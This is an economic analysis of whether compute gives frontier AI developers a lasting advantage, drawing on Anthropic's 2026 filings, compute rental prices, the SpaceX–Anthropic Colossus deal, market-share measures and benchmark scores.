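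These figures can't be quite right, because the total in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) is smaller than Kahn's $9.7 billion for research alone over the same six months. The EconoTimes total also agrees with Sacra's figures for the later quarter and the nine months. The most likely explanation is that the $9.7 billion is everything Anthropic spent on research and development, including salaries.

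A safer estimate comes from subtracting the entire cost of revenue, as if all of it were compute, from the $8.9 billion spent on compute. That leaves $6.5 billion, or 73%. Nearly all of this probably went to research and training, although some may have gone to serving free users of Anthropic's Claude models. The share was 60% in Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic in 2025 and about 71% at OpenAI in 2024, so 60% to 75% seems typical.

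That makes duplication far more expensive than in the example with the $1 billion model. If a second developer did as much research as Anthropic and the two split Anthropic's customers, their combined compute bill would be about 73% higher than Anthropic's alone, compared with 9% in that example.

Long contracts make a developer's fixed costs look larger than they are. Anthropic has to pay for much of its compute however much customers use, so even the chips that serve customers are a fixed cost until the contract ends. Committing to those chips doesn't create economies of scale, though, because a developer with twice as many customers has to contract for about twice as much serving capacity.

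### Reasoning at the time of use

Fixed costs may not remain this large a share of the total. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) compares the business to software, where high fixed costs and low marginal costs encourage companies to set low prices to win as many customers as they can. That tends to leave only a handful of companies. Reasoning models raise marginal costs because they use more inference compute on every request.

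By Ord's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in inference compute improves a model about as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining compute. A developer can therefore improve a model either way, but only pretraining is a fixed cost. Ord argues that there may be more room for smaller companies if the next hundredfold increase in compute goes into answering customers' queries.

Suppose that every answer in the earlier example now takes ten times as many tokens, so that customers need 10^17 tokens for the same work. One firm can supply them for $101 billion and two firms for $102 billion, so duplicating the model adds 1% to the total cost, down from 9%.

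Inference also suits a small developer because the amount can be adjusted to the task. Ord points out that a developer can use a thousand times the usual amount on a hard mathematical problem without using more on anything else, whereas a bigger pretraining run raises the cost of every answer. A small developer could in principle spend heavily only where customers will pay for it. However, Ord also notes that many methods of using more inference stop helping after a certain point.

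Ord's argument reverses if the extra inference happens during training. A developer can run a slow, careful version of its model on many problems and then train a new model to give the same answers quickly. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. A model played 25,000 games against itself using a search through possible moves, a new version learned to predict the moves the search had favored, and the process began again. The compute for this kind of training, like the compute for reinforcement learning, is a fixed cost because the developer pays for it before the new model has any customers.

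Anthropic's figures so far look more like this second case. Kahn reports that its cost of revenue rose 135% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its revenue rose 1,300%. Serving customers therefore took about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue in the later period, down from about 88 cents. If longer reasoning made each answer more expensive to produce, customers paid for the increase several times over. The share of compute used for research and training seems to have risen from 60% to about 73%. The 2025 estimate is uncertain, so the rise may not be real, but there is no sign of the fall we would expect from Ord's argument.

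The third quarter might change this. Anthropic's compute bill grew by about 75% in three months, and its revenue grew by 47%. If most of the new compute went to serving customers, the fixed share has started to fall. But it could equally have gone to research, and the nine-month total doesn't separate the two.

### Who can afford to enter

Having few firms may not matter much if new ones can enter easily. In 1982 Baumol and two co-authors described a contestable market, in which a newcomer can enter, undercut a firm that charges too much, and leave without a loss. The threat of entry keeps prices down even if there is only one firm, but only if newcomers have the same technology as established firms and no sunk costs.

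Korinek and Vipra thought the market for frontier models was contestable for anybody willing to spend enough. Their example was xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023 and which had a model in the top three of the leaderboard 17 months later. This is good evidence that money can buy entry, but weaker evidence that the market is contestable in Baumol's sense, which depends on entrants being able to get their money back.

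An AI developer can recover some of its costs because its chips and data centres remain useful to other developers. SpaceXAI, which now includes xAI, is one of Anthropic's largest suppliers of compute. But a trained model loses most of its value within months. Airlines are a discouraging precedent, because the American industry became concentrated after deregulation even though economists had once considered airlines the best real example of a contestable market, since an airline can move its planes to another route or lease them out.

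Some AI developers have already given up building frontier models. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and agreed to pay the company $650 million in a licensing deal. Amazon made a similar arrangement with Adept, and Google with Character.ai.

In the worked example, a firm enters if its share of gross profit covers its fixed cost. That rule would have kept out most of the firms that did enter. OpenAI's gross profit in 2025 was a little over $5 billion, little more than a quarter of what it spent on research and development, so by that rule the market had no room for it. Investors covered the difference because they expected the market to grow.

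Anthropic's history shows how much money investors will put into one frontier developer. Its first funding round, in 2021, raised $124 million, and a round in May 2026 raised $65 billion. Mowshowitz puts the total raised at $141 billion, of which the company still had $131 billion. So Anthropic had spent only about $10 billion of outside money to become a leading developer, and customers paid for the rest. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic planned in November 2026 to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion.

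A company starting today couldn't repeat Anthropic's path for $10 billion. Anthropic entered when a frontier model was far cheaper, and its revenue grew along with its costs. A newcomer would have to pay today's cost before it had any revenue.

Suppliers also have reasons to keep several developers in business, since each one is a customer. Four financial companies, including Bank of America and Blackstone, are funding a new business that will buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic. Dina reports that Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on the $63 billion deal if Anthropic defaults. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, Mistral and several other developers. OpenAI evidently saw this as a threat, because in its October 2024 funding round it insisted that its investors, including Nvidia, not invest in its rivals.

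Governments can also pay for developers to enter the market. Government-owned funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi have all invested in Anthropic, according to Sacra. These funds want a return like any other investor, so they will stop investing if the market has no room for another developer. A government that wanted its own developer for security reasons might continue anyway. So far, the large public programmes that Korinek and Vipra list are for chips: more than $50 billion in the United States, €43 billion in the European Union and $47.5 billion in China's latest state fund.

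### Entrants that don't need the revenue

A company that earns its money from other products can afford to give a model away, as Meta did with Llama. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta makes its money from advertising, so a free model cost it no sales, and that its first Llama was too far behind the frontier for anyone to pay much for it. They write that competition had pushed the price "all the way to zero".

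Entrants like this fall outside the worked example because they don't need a share of the gross profit to survive. They also reduce the gross profit available to everybody else, and other companies can build on their models. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, based its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, according to Sacra. Cursor could therefore sell a specialized model without paying for the pretraining, despite the economies of scope that were supposed to favor one big general-purpose developer.

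Open-weight developers have not made the frontier cheaper to reach. They still follow it by a few months, and most of them spend much less than the leaders. Z.ai, for example, used compute for research and training at about a tenth of Anthropic's rate in 2025. Open-weight developers do increase the number of companies that can supply models a few months behind the frontier. The premise that only a few companies can afford to compete is therefore false for those models, though much more plausible at the frontier. Ord adds that open-weight models become less attractive if they need a lot of inference, since the people who run them have to pay for it.

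### How concentrated the market is

Measures of concentration give very different answers:

| Measure | Date | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on generative AI | End of 2023 | OpenAI's models 69%, Google 7% | Korinek and Vipra |
| Corporate spending on AI | 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic 86% | Nicolas |
| Money spent on OpenRouter | October 2026 | Closed models 72% | Nicolas |
| Paid tokens on OpenRouter | October 2026 | Open models about 70% | Nicolas |

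By revenue, the market has two large sellers. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion in July 2026. Sacra's estimate for Anthropic that month was $65 billion, which leaves about $35 billion for OpenAI. Annualised figures multiply revenue from a recent month or so up to a full year, so they are higher than what a fast-growing company has actually earned.

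In one week of August 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranked only ninth by token use on OpenRouter, although its developer had the highest revenue in the industry. OpenAI's low-priced GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third.

Most of the disagreement between OpenRouter's token and spending figures comes from price. If closed models supply 30% of tokens at 6.2 times the price of open ones, they earn 30 × 6.2 = 186 for every 70 that open models earn, or 73% of the money. The two figures therefore measure the same usage in different ways. Prices also vary a lot within one company. Sacra lists Anthropic's prices per million output tokens as $10 for Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1.

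The measures also cover different customers. Most large companies buy directly from a developer or through a cloud provider, so OpenRouter's figures don't include them. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own chips pays no developer, so it appears in neither the revenue figures nor OpenRouter's. The revenue figures also leave out people who use a chatbot for free. OpenAI, which had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, is far ahead among them. Anthropic, by contrast, gets 74% of its revenue from fewer than 12,000 customers.

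The market looks much less concentrated when revenue is counted by seller instead of by developer. The 69% for OpenAI's models at the end of 2023 consists of 39% that customers paid to OpenAI and 30% that they paid to Microsoft for products running on the same models.

Revenue is the right measure for the premise about cost, because it has to pay for the next model. Real revenue figures also allow a rough version of the worked example. Serving costs took about 15% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 and nearly 60% of OpenAI's in 2025. Applying those shares to the July revenue gives a combined gross profit of about $70 billion a year. Each company spent about $19 billion a year on research and development in the same periods, so the gross profit would support between three and four developers of that size. The estimate leaves out what Google and others earn from their models,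 which would raise the number, and any growth in research spending since then, which would lower it. Google can also pay for its models out of its advertising business.

The premise holds at the frontier, where there are only three or four developers, but their ranking has changed. Anthropic was too small to be listed separately in the 2023 market share figures. In May 2026 it passed OpenAI in reported revenue and market value, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI lost first place within three years, even though it had most of the market in 2023 and the high cost of entry favored it.

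## Whether rivals can buy the same compute

Anthropic overtook OpenAI on rented compute, most of it from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also rent to OpenAI. This counts against the third premise, that rivals cannot get the same compute. For compute to be a moat, something besides price has to keep it from rivals, such as a shortage that lasts for years or contracts that already commit the supply.

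### Who has the compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has the best public estimates of how much compute AI developers use. It covers five developers in December 2025 and counts research, training and inference together. It measures compute in Nvidia H100 chips, with a newer chip counting as several.

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Approximate share of the world's compute |
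|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The shares are based on an assumed 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, but data centres take time to install them. A three-month delay gives 16 million and a six-month delay gives 12 million, which is why Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI at 10% to 15%. Either way, the five developers together had at most about half of the world's AI compute. The rest ran smaller developers' models, advertising and recommendation systems, and much else.

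OpenAI's lead was also small. It had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic, which is a lead of about two months if effective compute grows 11-fold a year. Google owned roughly a quarter of the world's compute, far more than either, but about half of that went to its cloud business, which includes renting chips to customers.

The two leading companies' share is growing, however. In 2025 OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled while the world's tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic, which together have about 20% of the world's compute, both kept up that pace, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

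Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects this to happen sooner. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that OpenAI and Anthropic take about a third of the compute that comes online in 2026 and will take 40% to 50% in 2027. He expects the world to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, bringing the total to just over 200. He was responding to an often simplified claim by the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel (no relation), that the leading labs' compute triples each year while the world's doubles. The interviewer was talking about electrical power.

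These figures don't quite support the interview's title. If the two companies finish 2026 with 11 gigawatts between them, then take 45% of what the world adds in 2027 and 75% in 2028, they would have about 86 gigawatts out of 200, or 43%. Patel gets to "most" because new chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, and the two companies would have a larger share of the new ones. He also called the highest version of the forecast very aggressive, and he wasn't sure that Google, Meta or Amazon would sell that much.

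### Chips, memory and power

Much of the public information about limits on compute supply comes from Dylan Patel, whose firm sells this kind of analysis. In *Dylan Patel on space data centers, the TSMC bottleneck returning in 2027* (TBPN Digest, 2026), he argued that by 2027 the main limit would be chip and memory manufacturing capacity, not electricity.

Chip factories print circuits on discs of silicon called wafers. According to Kandek's (2026) notes on another of Patel's interviews, a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest chips needs about 61,000 wafers of processors and 170,000 wafers of memory. Printing them takes about three and a half extreme-ultraviolet scanners running full-time. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these scanners, and it ships about 70 a year. About 300 are in use, many of them for phone and computer chips.

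Dwarkesh Patel asked why money doesn't solve this. He estimated that about $6 billion of factory equipment and buildings can make a gigawatt of AI chips every year, and that a gigawatt can bring a leading developer tens of billions of dollars a year. Dylan Patel agreed that factories would expand, but slowly, because each supplier waits until its own customers are sure. Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for ASML's scanners, has only recently accepted that it will have to supply mirrors for 100 scanners a year by the end of the decade. Dylan Patel expects no sudden expansion in the next two years.

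A developer that raises a lot of money today can't have many extra chips made for it within two years. It has to outbid someone else for chips that factories already plan to make. Nvidia strongly influences who gets them because it has reserved processor and memory supply for several years. It also invests in developers and is financing small cloud companies. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel argues that Nvidia finances the cloud companies to keep power in the industry spread out.

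Electricity is a small part of the cost of renting chips. According to notes published by 2ooks, doubling the price of power would add 10 cents per chip-hour, about 5% of a $2 rental price. Finding enough power in one place, with permits, is harder than paying for it. In July 2026 the Chinese news site TMTPost reported a lawsuit asking a court to shut down the gas turbines at SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre, alleging that SpaceX was running them without the required permits.

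Chinese developers are the clearest case of rivals that cannot buy the same compute, because American export controls stop them from buying the best chips at any price. Patel estimates that less than 10% of new AI capacity, measured in power, goes into China. Most of the leading Chinese developers have 100 to 200 megawatts each, while Anthropic will have more than 5,000 by the end of 2026. He attributes some of the gap to Chinese investors being less willing to risk money on start-ups, and he expects Chinese factories to close part of it from 2028, with chips that do less than half as much work per watt. The shortage has not pushed these developers out of the market, since they make most of the open-weight models that trail the frontier by about four months.

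### What compute rents for

Cloud companies rent compute by the chip-hour or, in large deals, by the megawatt-year, which is a year's use of enough chips to draw one megawatt. Early in 2026, a megawatt-year cost $10 million to $13 million, according to an earlier Dwarkesh Podcast interview. By August, Patel gave a range of $10 million to $15 million and said prices were starting to rise. Epoch AI estimated that chip-hour prices rose about 30% between the start of the year and May, and thought Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause.

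*3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of Patel's views, describes forecasts that the rent for an H100 would fall from $2 an hour in 2024 to $1 in 2026 as faster chips made it obsolete. Rents rose instead, because there were not enough faster chips and better models made the older ones more useful.

Open-weight models also keep rents from falling far. Patel says anyone can rent a rack of Nvidia chips, download the open-weight model Kimi, and sell tokens on OpenRouter for more than the rent. As long as this is profitable, somebody will pay the going rate for any chip that a frontier developer doesn't want. Small companies can also still get compute, though only in small amounts.

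Patel says SpaceX has been charging $25 million to $40 million per megawatt-year for compute that is available immediately. He still expects most compute to rent for under $20 million per megawatt-year at the end of 2027, because cloud companies typically can't borrow the money to build a data centre until a customer has signed, which fixes the price before the chips arrive. SpaceX had already built its data centres and could wait for the best offer.

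### Paying for compute in advance

The contract the builder shows its lenders is usually take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the compute contracts in the prospectus Anthropic published on 26 October at $630 billion. Anthropic could not cancel 70% of that amount.

Rijo and Nolan both report the $895.4 billion in the amended filing of 2 November. That figure is higher partly because it includes leases and contracts signed after September. A further amendment on 10 November raised the figure to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

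The payments stretch over almost twenty years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) breaks down the November total:

| Part of the $895.4 billion | Amount |
|---|---|
| Due in the twelve months after September 2026 | $69.8 billion |
| Due by the end of 2030, including the line above | $447.5 billion |
| Depends on conditions, or Anthropic or the supplier can end it | $213.8 billion |
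| Minimum payments to Google | $121.3 billion |
| Minimum payments to Amazon | $110 billion |

The $69.8 billion is slightly more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion. In the second quarter, the company had $2.08 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute. To match that ratio on $69.8 billion of compute, it would need about $145 billion of revenue, more than twice the third-quarter rate. Its revenue has grown twelvefold in the past year, so that is plausible. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the payments average about $116 billion a year.

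Contracting for compute too late has also cost Anthropic money. It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, and Rijo and Nolan agree on the causes. Anthropic mainly blamed its $5.0 billion of short-term compute, along with a $2.0 billion charge for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without that non-cash charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so compute was not the only reason for the loss.

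The extra cost of buying late is the difference between the short-term price and the long-term one, and Anthropic hasn't published either. If short-term compute cost only 13% more, the extra cost would account for the whole $567 million, and if it cost twice as much, the extra cost would be $2.5 billion. But revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the same quarter, and the company could hardly have served that many customers without the extra chips.

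### How SpaceX came to supply Anthropic

Most of this short-term compute probably came from a direct competitor. SpaceX owns xAI, which built two large data centres in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced it would take all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and draws more than 300 megawatts.

SpaceX published the price two weeks later, when it filed to sell shares. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June, and a right for either company to leave on 90 days' notice. The two companies have since enlarged the deal. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the terms in each company's filings:

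| | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion, from December |
| Total | About $44–46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Ends | May 2029 | During 2029 |
| Either side can first give notice | After three months | January and March 2027, under two agreements |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

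Anthropic is therefore sure of this compute only until the spring of 2027. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote on X that SpaceX had asked for the short term. SpaceX also told the US securities regulator that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers given the shortage", or SpaceX could use it for its own models.

The June terms covered about 325,000 chips, which works out to a high price of more than $5 per chip-hour. If each chip draws as much power as those in Colossus 1, Anthropic was paying about $34 million per megawatt-year, which is within Patel's range and two to three times the ordinary rate. The newer chips in Colossus 2 probably draw more, which would lower the figure somewhat. Outsiders can't calculate the rate for the October terms because Anthropic's filing doesn't give the capacity.

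According to SpaceX's accounts, an unnamed customer paid it about $5.03 billion in the third quarter, and Bloomberg has reported that the customer is Anthropic. That nearly matches the $5.0 billion of short-term compute that Anthropic blamed for its loss that quarter, so the two figures probably refer to the same spending.

SpaceX had reasons for renting out Colossus 1. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX struggled to use the site for Grok. Its engineers ran into delays linking Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than ten miles away, the network equipment was old, and the site had a mix of chip generations. SpaceX kept most of the capacity at its newer sites, which have uniform chips.

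By Epoch AI's estimates, Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That was about half of the compute SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025, and about a quarter of what Anthropic was using. So a developer well behind the frontier rented out about half of its compute to one of the leaders, within weeks. This suggests that having the chips was not a lasting advantage in itself. Anthropic had a model that could earn enough from them to justify the rent, and SpaceX did not.

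Other developers have bought compute from SpaceX too. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month, can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, and, according to Musk, wants more. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reflection AI, a much smaller developer, will pay $150 million a month until 2029. Its share of the capacity is tiny next to Anthropic's.

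### Suppliers that are also investors and competitors

Amazon, Google and Microsoft could in theory do the opposite of what SpaceX did and keep their compute for themselves. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns investors that these companies might "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn about its business from its orders.

Cloud providers have so far had good reasons to keep selling compute to rival AI developers. Amazon is the clearest case. Its stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper this spring, according to Fortune (2026), and it has promised to invest up to $20 billion more. It also earns money from renting chips to Anthropic and selling Claude to its own cloud customers. If Amazon cut Anthropic off, it would lose this income and its stake would lose value, and its own models would have to make up the difference.

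Google has more to lose from a strong Anthropic because its Gemini models compete directly with Claude. Yet Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the October and November filings. Google is selling Anthropic compute while renting additional compute from SpaceX for about $11 billion a year. Google evidently thinks it gains more from Anthropic's payments and from owning a stake in the company than from leaving Anthropic short of chips. That could change if chips stay scarce and Google needs them for Gemini's users, although the long contracts should make it hard for Google to back out quickly.

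Anthropic is trying to depend on these companies less. It has written software that moves work between chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and says this took years of investment. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it will lease chips in data centres that other companies build and manage for it, paying $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

Leasing on that scale requires loans, and lenders want more than Anthropic's promise to pay. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describes a company that bought Google's chips to lease them to Anthropic. The company has borrowed about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. If even Anthropic needs a guarantor, a new developer with no revenue would find it much harder to borrow for the same chips. This is probably the highest barrier for a start-up, but it doesn't keep out Google or Meta, which can borrow on their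 own credit.

### From revenue to compute and back

The best remaining case that compute is a competitive advantage is that leading developers can pay more for it than anyone else, and that this keeps them in the lead. A developer with a better model earns more from each chip, spends the extra money on more chips, and uses them for the research that produces the next model.

Patel's numbers show how strong this loop can be. He says that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million a year from each megawatt that serves customers. Leading developers have used about 40% of their compute for that and 60% for research and training. So

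revenue per dollar of compute = share used for customers × revenue per megawatt ÷ rent per megawatt = 0.4 × 50 ÷ 10 = 2.0

if the rent is $10 million. That is close to the $2.08 that Anthropic reported for the second quarter, which gives some support to Patel's figure. A company that earns only $15 million per megawatt, by selling somebody else's open-weight model, covers its rent if it does no research. If it put 60% of its compute into research, it would earn just 60 cents for each dollar it spent. To pay for that much research out of sales, a developer has to earn at least two and a half times the rent on the chips that serve its customers.

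The same calculation may explain why the third quarter was so expensive. Compute from SpaceX costs $34 million per megawatt, so it makes money if all of it serves customers and brings in $50 million. If 60% of it goes to research, Anthropic earns back 59 cents of each dollar it spends on that compute.

The loop gives the leaders an advantage through money, so a rival with money from elsewhere can join it. Patel thinks Meta and SpaceX are the only plausible candidates for third place because they are building data centres on their own credit, without waiting for a customer. They can then use the chips or rent them out at a high price. A rival with as much money as the leader could buy about as much compute, at least over two years, so the loop fails the two-year test unless the leader also earns more from each chip for some other reason.

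Suppliers can also take the profit out of the loop by raising their prices. SpaceX has done so, and Patel reports that memory makers are raising theirs quickly, while TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, is raising its own slowly. He adds that the leading labs would earn less per megawatt if safety rules kept them from releasing their best models, because competitors' models would then be nearly as good as the ones they could release.

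Anthropic has passed OpenAI in revenue even though, according to Epoch AI, its cloud compute bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that he would "rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center", according to Fortune.

### Committing to too much

A developer that contracts for too little compute has to pay short-term prices or turn customers away, but contracting for too much may bankrupt it. Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic has to arrange capacity years before it knows what its revenue will be, so it plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile of its forecasts.

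A standard formula from the study of inventories shows how cautious that is. Suppose that compute costs c per unit under a long contract and s per unit at short notice. An unneeded unit wastes c, and a unit that the developer should have signed for costs an extra s − c. The plan that is cheapest on average is to sign for enough that

chance of needing more = c ÷ s

If short-term compute costs twice as much, the developer should accept an even chance of running short. Planning for the 10th percentile of demand means accepting a 90% chance, which is cheapest only if short-term compute costs about 11% more. SpaceX's price was far above that. But the formula minimizes average cost and doesn't account for the risk of bankruptcy, so some extra caution makes sense. Such a plan leads to an expensive quarter, like the third, when demand exceeds the forecast.

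The commitments Anthropic has signed since then are much larger. Kahn reports that at the end of June it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, about 1% of what it has promised to spend. The company is offering lower token prices to customers who agree to minimum payments for several years. At the end of September it also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough for about two years of payments at the current rate with no revenue. Williams (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that it will then need hundreds of billions of dollars of revenue a year.

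If demand slowed for Anthropic alone, it could rent out its spare compute, as SpaceX did. If demand slowed for every developer, they would all have chips to rent out at once, and rents would fall. A newcomer with no old contracts could then rent the same chips for less than Anthropic had agreed to pay, and having the largest commitments in the industry would be a disadvantage.

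## Whether the developers with the most compute have the best models

The last of the four premises is that nothing else makes up for having less compute. If that is right, the developers with the most chips should have the best models, and a developer with far fewer shouldn't be able to catch up. Comparing seven developers is a rough way to test this.

The table below measures model quality with the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. The index combines nine tests into one score, with equal weight on office work, coding, science and general ability. In the version introduced on 27 October 2026, 60% of the weight is on tests with private questions or answers, which are hard for developers to train their models on. The November scores come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and its page on *Claude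 Fable 5.2 (max)*.

| Developer | Compute, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | Best model on the index | Score and date | Annualised revenue, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62, November 2026 | About $35 billion |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60, November 2026 | – |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65, November 2026 | $65 billion |
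| Meta | 1.00 | Muse Wonder | 50 at most, October 2026 | – |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | Grok | 50 at most, October 2026 | – |
| Moonshot AI | Perhaps 0.1–0.2 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46, October 2026 | – |
| DeepSeek | Perhaps 0.1–0.2 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32, October 2026 | – |

The compute figures for the two Chinese developers are guesses based on Dylan Patel's remark that most leading Chinese developers have 100 to 200 megawatts, converted at OpenAI's ratio of chips to power. The October article gives no overall score for Meta or SpaceXAI, but neither can have scored above 50, because Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next at 50. The revenue column is mostly empty because Google, Meta and SpaceX earn most of their money from other businesses.

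Of these developers, the three with the most compute have the three best models, and the two with the least have the lowest known scores. Compute is a much worse predictor of rank within the groups. Anthropic is third in compute and first on the index. Meta had only 16% less compute than Anthropic, but its best model in October was at least eight points behind Anthropic's.

The ranking of the top models also depends on who tests them, so although three companies are clearly at the frontier, it is much less clear which one is ahead. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's own index in October, and that Gemini 4 Argon had tied Claude Fable 5.1, although Artificial Analysis had Argon eight points behind the leader that month. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues,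 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra above Fable 5.2 on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design and law. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reported that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but was three points behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

Part of Anthropic's lead also comes from spending more compute on each answer. Fable 5.2 took 44 minutes and cost $26.54 per task on the index. Opus 5.5 scored 35 on its lowest effort setting and 58 on its highest, which cost ten times as much. A model's score on the index therefore reflects both how good the model is and how much compute it uses per answer.

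### xAI and Meta

xAI had a great deal of compute before it had many customers. Epoch AI estimates that its two Memphis data centres held about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It also seems to have used far more training compute on one model than its rivals did. Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute next to scores on its own index, which runs on a different scale from the one above:

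| Model | Release | Training compute (operations) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Grok 4 took nearly eight times as much training compute as GPT-5 and 86 times as much as Kimi K2.5, yet their scores are within each other's margins of error. Kimi K2.5 came out six and a half months after Grok 4, so its developer, Moonshot, had better algorithms. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, that explains less than a twofold difference in compute. Epoch AI labels the figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but the Grok 4 figure would have to be several times too high for the model to look efficient. One likely reason for the inefficiency is that xAI had scaled up reinforcement learning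 until it took as much compute as pretraining, and the returns to reinforcement learning diminish steeply.

The company then recovered with Grok 4.6, released in August 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) reports that the model scored 61 on an older version of the Artificial Analysis index, level with OpenAI's best model and 23 points above Grok 4.3. By then the company had rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, although it was also expanding Colossus 2. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) attributes the gain to a longer training run, a better training recipe, high-quality engineering data and AI-written material. Of these, only the longer run is mainly a matter of compute.

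By late October SpaceXAI was again at least eight points behind the leader. On 10 November Elon Musk said that the company's unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5 and predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months (International Business Times UK, November 2026). Anthropic released a better model than Opus 5.5 the same month.

Meta had similar troubles. By Epoch AI's estimate, it owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, but it used roughly half of them to select posts and advertisements for its social networks. In 2025 it reportedly discussed abandoning its largest model, Llama 4 Behemoth. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then offered leading researchers very high pay to join a new laboratory and promised them as much compute as anyone in the industry, which may have helped with hiring.

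Meta's spending brought it back near the frontier. Its Muse Spark, from April 2026, scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, when the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored between 156 and 158. Meta has not overtaken them, though. The next version of Muse Spark was about nine points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index in July, and in October Meta's Muse Wonder led only one of the nine tests, the one on work with PDF documents.

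### Anthropic

Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025 but more revenue five months later. An internal OpenAI memo cited by Epoch AI put Anthropic's capacity then at 1.4 gigawatts and OpenAI's at 1.9. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $80 billion in October 2026.

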